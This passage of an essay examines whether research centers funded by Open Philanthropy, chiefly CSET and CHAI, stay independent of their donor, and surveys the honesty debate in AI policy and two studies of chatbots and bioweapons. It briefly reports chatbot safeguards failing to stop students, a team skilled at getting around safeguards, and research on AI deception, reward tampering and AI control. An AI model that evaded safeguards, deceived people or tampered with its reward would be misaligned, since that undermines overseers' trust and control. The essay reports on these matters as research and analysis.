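Critics replied that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. One commenter compared it to campaigning for a minimum wage of $15 an hour, because that can pass, while preferring $20. The commenter added that the campaigner must not misrepresent that preference in other settings. The comparison therefore defends supporting a compromise only when the preferred policy is not concealed.

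Other critics denied that people held the beliefs in question. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5 percent if a regulator required them. Someone who agrees with him can support such policies without secretly wanting to halt everything. Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had singled out for his silence, answered that he had never hidden his views. In his *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published the same month, he wrote that a lasting global pause would reduce the risk further but would be hard to achieve and very costly.

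Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, separated beliefs about danger from beliefs about policy. He said he would press a button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, and he agreed that people should state the risk of catastrophe clearly. But he doubted that calling for a general pause would lead governments to adopt good policy. He drew a comparison with climate change, where he thought pressure on scientists to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause.

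Alfour conceded in his follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, that the first essay had lacked nuance. He defined a lie as "anti-information", which makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, and he included omissions. Not every policy paper that leaves out extinction is a lie by that definition, because a reader of a paper on chip exports may form no belief about the author's view of AI. The definition does apply when someone asks about the worst case and the speaker tries to sound calmer than they are.

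### What people said in public

The public record supports the open version for the grants themselves. Coefficient Giving still publishes Muehlhauser's post, with a note that some of its content may be outdated. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, open in August 2025, said that AI could cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years and listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. The staff expected many strong applicants to disagree with them about AI, but they excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk. Applicants could therefore doubt the donor's fears but still had to explain how their project would help. One of the seven examples of research the staff might fund was CSET's report on the semiconductor supply chain and national competitiveness.

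Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure at the funder, was just as explicit three days after Leahy and Alfour's essay appeared. Writing for himself in *We're Not Ready*, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if people built very advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote partly because people had asked whether he favored a pause. He had spent months promoting responsible scaling policies, so he was publicly stating an alarming belief while working for a moderate policy.

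The evidence about how individuals spoke to officials is less reassuring. Eli Tyre, commenting on Leahy and Alfour's essay, described talks with policy staff during a grant evaluation. He thought many of them said true things but left out beliefs "so extreme or weird-sounding that they would lose credibility". They might argue for regulation by pointing to AI-designed bioweapons, which they did fear, without mentioning that they also feared an AI takeover. Tyre named nobody and said he was far from the policy world himself.

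*You aren't in charge of the Overton window* (2026), an insider's account, goes further. It says that people in effective altruism, the movement many of these donors and staff come from, spoke for years of near-term harms and "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction, and that the reasoning was "explicit and constantly discussed". The author admits to having blurred the terms too. This is the best evidence for deliberate concealment, but it is one person's recollection of a whole movement and does not identify any center.

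The essay mainly argues that such plans rarely work, because a speaker who softens a claim now to shift opinion later has to predict how allies, opponents and journalists will react, and then how people will react to those reactions. It attributes the rise in public interest in AI risk to sudden improvements in the technology, and argues that the movement's cautious language left it unprepared to make its case. It concedes that most of the effort to build credibility in those years seems to have helped. Rob Bensinger, whose criticism of effective altruists prompted the essay, also thought the movement's overall effect on AI risk was probably positive, though he was very unsure. The essay advises coalition partners to be open with one another about their different motives.

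In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) urged people to say what they believe, "perhaps especially" if they work in AI policy. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and take it less seriously. He was drawing on his own conversations, so his advice may suit a speaker already known for such views better than a junior analyst at a defense think tank.

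The dispute over one Senate hearing shows how hard it is to prove concealment from the outside. Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses, including Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who had since left the center, about catastrophic risks from AI and how soon they might arrive. Oliver Habryka, another commenter on the essay, quoted Matheny's reply as "I don't know" and thought it met Tyre's definition of a lie. Arthur Conmy first thought Peters was asking about timing and Matheny had answered by describing the uncertainty. Ben Pace pointed out that the other witnesses had addressed apocalyptic risk directly, and concluded that Matheny had avoided the subject without misleading anyone. Conmy then mostly agreed. But Habryka, Conmy and Pace were all inferring what Matheny believed, and none of them produced a private statement that contradicted his testimony.

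## The case that the difference shows independence

Many researchers at these centers may not share their donor's fear of AI, in which case they have no such fear to conceal. Or they may share it and still think that other problems deserve their time. Either possibility could explain why a center's priorities differ from its donor's, even if the center never drifted from its original purpose or planned the difference.

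### Why an echo is worth little

*Academic freedom* is the principle that scholars may choose their questions and publish their answers without being punished by an employer, a government or a patron. It also protects the people who rely on scholars' work, because a report is informative only if its writer could have reached a different conclusion.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain AI system is dangerous and asks a center to investigate. An independent center reports danger 90 percent of the time if the system is dangerous, and 30 percent of the time if it is safe. If the center reports danger, the official should raise the estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent. The table repeats the calculation for a center that leans toward a worried donor's view and for one that always agrees with the donor.

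| Center | Reports danger if the system is dangerous | Reports danger if it is safe | Official's estimate after a report of danger | Official's estimate after a report of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Leans toward the donor | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Always echoes the donor | 100% | 100% | 50% | No such report |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. The official learns nothing from a center that always repeats its donor's view. If a center has a known bias, the official learns little when it confirms the donor's view and a good deal when it contradicts that view. The most valuable findings a center under suspicion can publish are therefore those its funder did not want.

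Open Philanthropy also needs centers that pursue other agendas. It has spent heavily on the assumption that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and it would waste much of that money if it were wrong about how that would happen. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) argues that when funding makes a research community's views more uniform, the community becomes more prone to confirmation bias and to blind spots that a community with more varied views would probably correct.

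Officials have particular reason to care, because they get much of their science secondhand. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced which policy documents American government bodies cited between 1998 and 2021. When the cited document drew on scientific research, it came from a think tank more often than from another government body or an international organization. Congressional committees also preferred think tanks aligned with the majority party. A donor who dictated a think tank's conclusions would have a direct way to influence government, at least until officials noticed.

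General support suits a donor who wants independent work. A center with a project grant has to ask permission to drop the question it was funded to study. With general support, the director can pursue a subject the donor thinks unimportant and need not defend the choice until the money runs out. This freedom shrinks as the grant nears its end and the director prepares to ask for another. Dependence on one donor makes this worse. Stan reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An analyst whose post depends on a grant usually lacks the protection of a tenured professor at CHAI, who keeps a salary whatever the donor thinks.

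### Two studies of AI and biological weapons

Berger and Oehlsen explain that Open Philanthropy gave its early grantees so much freedom because in 2015 it saw few obvious ways to improve the outcome. By 2025 its stated principles included supporting people who disagreed with it, in the hope that the best ideas would win over time.

Their main example is the pair of conflicting studies on language models and biological weapons. They do not name the more alarming paper, but their description closely matches *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), which describes a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate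 viruses and gave relevant guidance, and their safeguards did little to stop the students. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, but conceded that chatbots could not yet lead a novice reliably through the whole process.

They also called the exercise qualitative and not a rigorous experiment. No group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots helped beyond what a search engine provides.

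Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) addressed exactly that in the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups planning an attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet plus one of two language models, assigned at random. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four biologists and four security experts then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's *viability* was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other.

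Plans written with a language model scored 3.30 on average, and plans written without one scored 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to support an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not assist with planning such an attack.

With only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The published t-value of −0.49 implies a standard error of about 0.22 / 0.49 = 0.45 points, so a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The makeup of the teams also seemed to matter more than the software. An extra team, skilled at getting around the models' safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of published research. However, fewer experts scored that plan, and they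 did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

These two papers disagree less than their headlines suggest. Soice and colleagues asked whether chatbots would provide dangerous information, and Mouton and colleagues asked whether chatbots improved a plan more than the internet alone would. Both answers can be right if the chatbots mostly repeated what was already online, as Mouton and colleagues thought they did. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge that the conditions differed. Neither result settles how dangerous today's far more capable models are. As early as February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said their models were approaching the point where they could help design biological weapons.

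Still, the RAND result is evidence against the serious charge that Open Philanthropy funds work that is "always going to give the same result". The charge comes from *Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay about research on AI and bioterrorism. The essay objects that much of the evidence in one policy paper came from a single experiment without a control group. RAND ran a controlled experiment and got a different result. In reply to the essay, Smith pointed to another paper with Open Philanthropy funding, which argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access to it would not help much.

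RAND does not seem to have held a house position either. RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, written by two of its researchers and three from Johns Hopkins, urged governments to move faster on the danger. The null result also had some outside support from OpenAI's own experiment, which found "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, according to Walsh (2024). Walsh noted that critics disputed OpenAI's statistics and that neither study tested whether anyone could make a weapon. OpenAI, unlike Open Philanthropy, also had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer.

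However, Berger and Oehlsen say only that they had funded the groups behind both papers, not that they had paid for the papers themselves. The RAND report credits gifts from RAND's supporters and income from its operations, without naming a donor. It also thanks RAND's president, Jason Matheny, formerly of CSET, for emphasizing research on AI and biological risks. The researchers were evidently free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but someone with concerns close to the donor's had encouraged research on the subject.

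### Influence without instructions

A funder can shape a field by choosing whom to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes *industrial selection*, in which a company finds scientists whose views and methods already suit it, funds them, and otherwise leaves them alone. Nobody needs to lie or take orders. The funded scientists publish more, get promoted and train students, so their approach spreads. General support does not prevent this, because the funder selects the scientists before the grant begins.

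Funders can also influence research by selecting its topics. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these, 40 percent concerned lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10 percent concerned highly processed food. Each study of exercise may have been sound, but together they drew attention away from the sponsors' products.

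*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a related tactic, in which a propagandist passes on only the favorable results of honest research. The tactic works best when the question is hard, each study is small, many scientists are working on it, and officials know few of them. Research on AI catastrophe meets most of these conditions. The model also suggests that hearing from as many scientists as possible would help officials resist the tactic.

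Open Philanthropy does not sell a product that its grantees might criticize, so the comparison with industry is limited. But a donor can favor grantees who share its beliefs as easily as a company can favor those who help its profits. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports that the funder's first open call for proposals on AI governance covered six subject areas. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of new AI safety organizations, assumes that the world is not ready for transformative AI. Founders who reject that premise are unlikely to apply, though those who do apply may disagree with the donor about almost everything else.

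Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations that wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found the same people on the boards and staff of several members, and says that many of the organizations grew with money from effective altruism. Shared careers are weak evidence that any particular finding is biased, but they make it more likely that the evaluators will all overlook the same thing.

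### What research on think tanks has found

Studies of nuclear and defense think tanks are the most relevant to the AI centers, since these think tanks also advise governments on catastrophic weapons. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examines funding from companies that make nuclear weapons systems and from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Other scholars had described the field as full of self-censorship and conformity, and some suspected that donors were partly responsible. Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed people in the field and collected data on who funded leading foreign policy think tanks, mostly in Europe and the United States. They concluded that conflicts of interest shape foreign policy analysis, especially on nuclear weapons. According to a summary by Responsible Statecraft, *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*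 (2023), the study describes the industry influencing what think tanks publish and working to censor its critics.

Interviews suit this subject because they can reveal pressure that never appears in print. But the funding data covered a single period, so the data cannot show that a think tank's views changed after it received the money. The researchers also have a position on such funding. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* calls for public disclosure of funding and notes that Pelopidas's research program refuses money from such donors.

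Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found a clear correlation between arms-industry funding and the policies that think tanks recommended on the war in Ukraine. Freeman did not try to establish which caused which. The funding may have changed what the think tanks recommended, or arms companies may have funded think tanks that already agreed with them. Which of these happened matters little for whether the published debate is balanced, but it is essential for judging whether a particular analyst is independent.

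The best causal evidence on self-censorship comes from economics. In early 2025, a list circulated of words that American agencies were flagging in research grants, such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, used 28,081 working papers from January 2020 through June 2026 to compare economists at universities that relied heavily on federal research money with those at universities that relied on it less. After the list appeared, the share of papers using a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the more dependent universities. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned those topics, so the economists were not just rewording their abstracts.

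The decline also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. Rohner and colleagues take this as a sign of self-censorship, since the government had no direct hold over those papers. But when they classified each economist only by the economist's own university, rather than by where the whole team worked, the estimate fell to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

An analyst at a think tank could likewise avoid a subject that might upset the main donor, even in a project that someone else paid for. But the economists were responding to a government that was canceling grants. By January 2026 the National Science Foundation had reportedly canceled or suspended 1,996 of them. Open Philanthropy has said publicly that it welcomes disagreement, and a grantee who believes this has much less reason to keep quiet.

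### Disagreement followed by renewal

A center that pursues its own topics may be independent, or its donor may have selected it because those topics were acceptable. A center gives clearer evidence of independence when it publicly contradicts the donor on something the donor cares about, for example by arguing that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe rather than by disputing the donor's view of chip subsidies. If the donor then renews the grant on similar terms, it has shown that it will fund conclusions it did not choose. One renewal could be an exception, so a pattern across several grantees would be more convincing.

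The closest case is the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of human extinction and tried to persuade one another. The forecasters rated the danger from AI much lower than the specialists did. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy gave FRI $75,000 for its report on the tournament, calling the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

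Berger and Oehlsen remember this award as the top prize in an essay contest. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it was a separate award, larger than the contest's $50,000 first prizes. The contest drew 135 entries, and most of the winners also argued that the danger was smaller or further off than the funder believed. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and sometimes rewarded a clear argument they thought was wrong.

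Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament. It recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI's future research in December 2022, after the tournament ended but before the report won its prize. So the funder backed the institute and then rewarded it for an unwelcome finding, which is good evidence that it tolerates such findings. But a prize is weaker evidence than a renewed grant, and this one, at $75,000, was small compared with the main grants. FRI also had ties to the donor's circle. Bak-Coleman points out that its co-founder Page Hedley had been a research fellow at CSET and had run the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker.

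RAND meets the first half of the test because it published a result that ran against the funder's fears. The funder's leaders later cited that result with approval, but they did not mention a new grant in their essay. Open Philanthropy renewed CSET's funding in 2021, but the renewal is evidence of independence only if the center had by then contradicted Open Philanthropy on something important.

If FRI, RAND and most of the contest winners were wrong, they understated the risk, so their treatment is weak evidence of how the funder would respond to a grantee more alarmed than itself. Outsiders can also see the grantees that won renewal more easily than those that did not, or those that never applied because they expected a refusal. The records may become even less useful. Berger wrote in 2025 that the public database generally left out grants funded by other donors, who had supplied about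 15 percent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed the year before, and that Open Philanthropy might retire the database.

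## Whether CSET departed from its founding purpose

In 2019, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the $55 million grant that launched CSET, which are good evidence of the center's original purpose. CSET also keeps public lists of what it writes.

### What CSET and its funder wanted in 2019

The grant page describes CSET's plans and Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding them. CSET planned to give policymakers nonpartisan technical advice on emerging technologies and security, starting with AI. Its first goal was to assess technology around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers. It would also write reports and give briefings with practical options, and prepare staff, students and faculty for important policy jobs. None of these goals mentions accidents or catastrophe.

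Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET do mention risks from advanced AI. It expected growing demands for government action on AI and thought the details of that action could greatly affect the risks. It also thought officials in national security and foreign policy were "often overly focused on technological superiority." It considered accidents and arms races among the most important risks, and thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make both much worse. It hoped well-advised officials would take those dangers seriously.

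CSET could therefore have met all of its own goals without publishing anything about accidents. Its staff reviewed the page before publication, so they knew what the funder hoped for, but the page records no promise to write about accidents.

### Danzig's argument against relying on superiority

Open Philanthropy got its worry about superiority from Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. It had supported his work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and paid for outreach about his CNAS report, *Technology Roulette* (2018).

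Danzig accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek better technology than its adversaries, but argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security." Superiority is meant to deter attacks, but deterrence does nothing to prevent a malfunction. Because new military technologies are complex, opaque and connected to one another, Danzig expected accidents, sabotage and what he called *emergent effects*, which appear in a whole system but not in any single part. He cited the First World War as an emergent effect of how countries had adapted to new technology.

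Danzig then argued that success makes the problem worse, because other countries soon acquire whatever the leading country invents, and many of them spend less on safety. Each new owner also adds more ways for systems to interact. An American advance in military AI could therefore lead to an accident in another country's armed forces that could also affect the United States. Danzig saw little and declining benefit in the usual remedy of keeping "humans in the loop", and admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks.

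He advised the military to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks and to design systems that fail safely, before the armed forces come to depend on them. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their own technology, through shared reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties.

If CSET had followed this argument closely, it would have written often about how AI systems fail and treated an AI accident in China as an American problem. If it had ignored the argument, it would mostly have measured which country was ahead in AI.

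### The funder's reservations

Open Philanthropy listed several doubts about the grant. Advanced AI might still be too speculative for useful advice. Heavy government involvement, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful, and CSET might bring it about just by drawing attention to AI and security. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it trusted CSET to communicate carefully, so in saying little publicly about catastrophe, CSET was acting as its funder had hoped.

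Open Philanthropy's most specific reservation was that it would need to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny left. People in defense, intelligence and policymaking had vouched for him in confidential reference calls. Open Philanthropy considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money. It thought he combined these qualities with government experience "to a unique degree."

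### Matheny's departure and the later grants

Matheny left CSET after about two years to join the White House, where he held senior posts on technology and national security until June 2022. *CSET at Three*, CSET's review of its early work, dates his appointment to February 2021, and Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reports that CSET announced it on March 8. In July 2021, CSET announced that Dewey Murdick, its director of data science, would succeed him.

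Open Philanthropy made one general support grant shortly before Matheny left and a much larger one shortly after Murdick took over.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55.00 million over five years | Launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | $8.00 million | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| Soon after | $3.33 million over three years | A project on biological research that could be misused |
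| Total | $105.25 million | |

CSET gave a different figure in 2021, announcing that new agreements with Open Philanthropy had increased its funding by $42 million. That figure very probably included the biology project, which Open Philanthropy recorded as a separate grant under its program on biosecurity and pandemics. The two grants, of $38.92 million and $3.33 million, add up to $42.25 million. CSET also said its total funding would exceed $100 million. That total must include the $8 million from January, because the launch grant and the $42.25 million come to only $97.25 million.

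The public record does not show whether the funder reconsidered its support, as it had said it would. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* states that the money was meant particularly for CSET's work on security and AI, but does not mention Matheny or assess his successor, Murdick. Open Philanthropy had about half a year to review the change in leadership, and it already knew Murdick, whom it had named first among the founding team in 2019. An informed renewal is therefore plausible, though these facts do not prove there was a review.

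Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been a risk and the renewal was "a huge tangible validation." Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, said the funder could trust CSET to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement. Her remark suggests that general support still came with a stated purpose, even though CSET's researchers chose their own topics.

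Matheny's departure also served one of CSET's founding goals, preparing people for policy jobs. In its first three years, CSET employed 95 staff and 78 students, and 19 of them moved into public service. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security in the Biden administration. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, another member of the founding team, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that some people considered this a conflict of interest, because a major investor in Anthropic had funded CSET and the staff promoted policies that Anthropic supported.

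### The founding team and the other donors

Most of the people Open Philanthropy named in 2019 came from government or national security. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council and as a military appeals judge. Helen Toner was the exception. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate before joining CSET as director of strategy.

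With this team, which included a former CIA specialist on China, CSET was always likely to write about China and cybersecurity. Recruitment therefore shaped the agenda, but the funder knew who the recruits were when it made the grant and called them impressive. It can hardly have been surprised by the subjects they chose.

Funding from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation is the best early test of whether a new donor pulled CSET toward other topics. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for a program on AI and cybersecurity, which CSET launched two months later. That timing fits the drift explanation, but Hewlett's description of the planned work included accident risk in cyber operations. When Hewlett gave another $3 million in 2022, the plans included ways that AI applications could fail and the danger that competition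 in AI and cyber could destabilize relations between countries. Wyatt Hoffman of CSET examined a danger of this kind in research on machine learning for cyber defense, which CSET's summary said could cause "more aggressive and destabilizing engagements between states." Danzig would have recognized that as an emergent effect. Hewlett's money paid for a new program without moving CSET away from the concern in the 2019 grant.

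CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor to have given more than $10 million in total. Donors that have given between $1 million and $10 million include Hewlett, the Musk Foundation and Google's charitable arm. Microsoft, Nvidia, Scale AI and the defense contractor Leidos have given smaller amounts.

The balance may now be changing. Open Philanthropy's agreements were due to support CSET through 2025, but the annual report from CSET (2026) does not list it among the 2025 donors. The relationship may not have ended, because the list covers only gifts made that year. However, CSET said in a September 2026 job notice that it expects a research lead to contribute to funding proposals and meet prospective funders. In 2021 Murdick praised a model that freed researchers from short-term project deliverables. If project grants replace Open Philanthropy's general support, donors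 with narrower interests will have more influence on CSET's agenda than they had in its first six years.

### What CSET has published

CSET published its first papers in September 2019, and it was already using the language of technological leadership in 2020, its first full year of publishing, under Matheny. In February 2020, Andrew Imbrie and colleagues urged the United States to work with its allies to promote democratic values in AI. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) began from the premise that there would be substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI. A paper on AI chips followed in April.

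*CSET at Three* highlights six areas of work: high-skill immigration, the AI workforce, chip supply chains, cybersecurity, a map of the world's scientific research, and China. CSET says it has been interested in talent and chips since its beginning, so Matheny's departure cannot have caused the mainstream agenda.

Sample pages from CSET's *Reports*, its online list of publications, give a rough picture of later years. The table sorts the items by main subject and leaves out translations. The items date from January–February and June–July 2022, June–July 2024, and July 2025 to February 2026.

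| Main subject | 2022 | 2024 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, supply chains and trade | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Workforce and education | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| AI safety, risk and governance | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Other, including cyber, space, drones and patents | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 14 |

The samples are small and some items could go in more than one row, so a difference of two or three items means little. But they give no sign that CSET stopped writing about risk. The increase in the third row partly reflects general work on governance, such as a 2024 report by CSET researchers that advises agencies to rely on their existing legal powers in the near term. Only one item from 2022 and two from 2025–26 deal mainly with AI safety, the harm that AI systems cause, or the prospect of AI that builds its own successors, so such work was a small part of the output in both periods.

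CSET has worked on the subjects it said it would. Its first goal was to assess foreign technology, and much of its work on China does that. In its first three years, CSET translated 357 Chinese and Russian documents, and in 2025 its researchers analyzed 2,857 notices of Chinese defense contracts related to AI. Its reports on trade and chips gave officials practical options, which was its second goal.

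A few publications are harder to connect to the 2019 grant. In 2022 CSET reported on high school cybersecurity competitions. In 2025 its researchers studied apprenticeships at drug manufacturers in North Carolina and mapped more than 34,000 pieces of space debris. These are the best examples of drift in the samples, and they make up a small share of the work. Even they fall within the broad terms of the grant page, which allowed for important technologies besides AI.

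The way CSET chooses topics could lead to more departures from its founding purpose. According to its funding policy, the agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from gaps that staff notice. Officials rarely ask about the loss of control over AI, so whether CSET studies it depends mainly on the staff.

### The work on accidents and AI safety

Some staff have repeatedly pursued CSET's founding purpose. Toner and Zachary Arnold wrote the policy brief *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, and in September 2021 the magazine *National Defense* interviewed Toner about it and about how to build safe and trustworthy military systems. The brief was close to what Open Philanthropy had wanted, because it presented accidents as a security problem to people who work in defense.

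In a February 2022 brief, Toner and Ashwin Acharya examined the progress of research on AI safety. They used CSET's map of science, which groups papers by how they cite each other, to look at work on robustness (a system's ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (people's ability to understand how a system reaches its outputs) and reward learning (the attempt to teach a system what people want). CSET reports that they found eight groups of papers with significant research on these problems. Reward learning is relevant to Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with its reward. But they measured research activity, and a reader who did not already worry about that danger might not have noticed the connection.

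The clearest recent example is *When AI Builds AI*, which CSET published in January 2026. Toner wrote it with 13 others, including Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who took part in the dispute about honesty. It came from a closed workshop in July 2025 on how far AI systems could take over the research that produces their successors, and it describes where the experts agreed and disagreed, and what evidence could show who was right. In the annual report, Toner called the subject increasingly central among AI insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations." CSET was raising the question before most officials had thought to ask it, whereas a center driven by official demand would have waited for them to ask.

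A report from late 2025 used records of AI incidents to identify six ways AI causes harm. A CSET blog post by Kendrea Beers and Cody Rushing also explained *AI control*, the effort to get useful work from AI agents even when they misbehave. CSET published a Chinese translation of the post in November 2025. Most of CSET's translations help Americans understand China, but this one offers Chinese readers a method for keeping AI under control. That fits Danzig's advice to help opponents manage their own technology, though this is only one blog post.

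CSET also pays other researchers to work on AI safety through its Foundational Research Grants program, which Toner directs. The projects include work by the Center for AI Safety on measuring and reducing deception by AI systems, and work at Berkeley on which risks from the most advanced models would be intolerable. The program's open call concerns the dangers of AI models that companies use internally.

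An earlier call offered up to $750,000 per project for research on *assurance*, meaning evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, according to *Less than $750k grants for general purpose AI assurance*. Engineers can already produce such evidence for ordinary software and for machines that do a specific task in a specific setting. CSET's *AI assurance for general purpose systems in open ended domains* explains that these methods do not suit general-purpose AI, which can encounter situations that nobody tested. Research on this problem is much closer to Karnofsky's concern than most of CSET's own reports are.

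CSET has funded research by the Center for AI Safety, the group that the donor Michael Dickens contrasted it with, though he could easily have missed this. But some of CSET's other grants have little to do with catastrophe, such as one that improved how a software foundation handles reports of security problems.

### How much emphasis safety gets now

The annual report for 2025 describes seven research teams, and none has AI safety as its main subject. The governance team wrote about how AI causes harm, but it also testified on protecting American advantages over China in the most advanced AI. CSET's first spring symposium was called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, a title that comes very close to the attitude Danzig warned against. In October it held a conference called *China's AI Leap*, with the chairman of the House committee on China as the main speaker.

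However, writing about China does not necessarily encourage a race. In 2019 CSET researchers examined a widely repeated claim that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research and found it was probably about ten times too high. Mark Lewis, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled colleagues saying that "according to CSET China is not 10 feet tall." Exaggerated fear of a rival is a common reason to neglect safety, so correcting it serves the purpose of the 2019 grant without mentioning accidents. Other CSET findings were less reassuring. In 2022 Daniel Chou found that China's lead in the quantity of AI research was larger than many English-language sources suggested, and in 2025 another team warned that China's varied approaches to advanced AI could threaten American leadership. These findings look more like independent research than a campaign to calm or alarm officials.

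CSET's work on safety only partly matches the 2019 grant. Its staff have written about accidents and loss of control throughout its history, and its outside grants go further. But its main reports and event titles focus far more on competition with China than on the danger that this competition could cause a disaster. Its private briefings might change this assessment, since CSET had given 200 of them by May 2020 and outsiders do not know how often accidents came up.

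The imbalance has existed from the start, so it is poor evidence that CSET departed from its founding purpose. Its funder has also come to want democracies to stay ahead in AI, a goal Danzig would have accepted only with warnings about its side effects.

CSET's current leaders are also unlikely to have forgotten the original concern. Toner was interim executive director when she testified to the Senate in April 2026. She is now executive director, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*. Cara LaPointe, the new director of analysis, came from the Navy and had earlier helped found a Johns Hopkins institute that works to make autonomous systems trustworthy, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*.

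After taking over, Toner, who had worked for CSET's original funder, reviewed the center's strategy. She chose four priorities for 2026: analyzing the American and Chinese technology sectors, helping the United States use AI responsibly for national security, building a new tool for tracking scientific research, and working on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. She expanded the last of these but kept competition with China at the top of the list.

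## Whether CHAI's research still serves the concern it was funded for

Open Philanthropy had to hope that CSET's specialists in China and defense would take AI accidents seriously, but it could rely on CHAI's director, Stuart Russell, who has warned for years that people might lose control of advanced AI. If CHAI's research has moved away from that danger, it is not because Russell never cared about it.

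### What the funder wanted from CHAI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. The grant's main purpose was to build the field of AI safety. Open Philanthropy expected the center to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and to give people already working on safety more time for it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. By that standard, a safety paper at an ordinary machine learning conference is a success.

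Open Philanthropy also wanted to support Russell himself. It judged him more focused on the risks of advanced AI "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic" it knew of, and it thought he communicated well and had a good reputation. He had also co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks.

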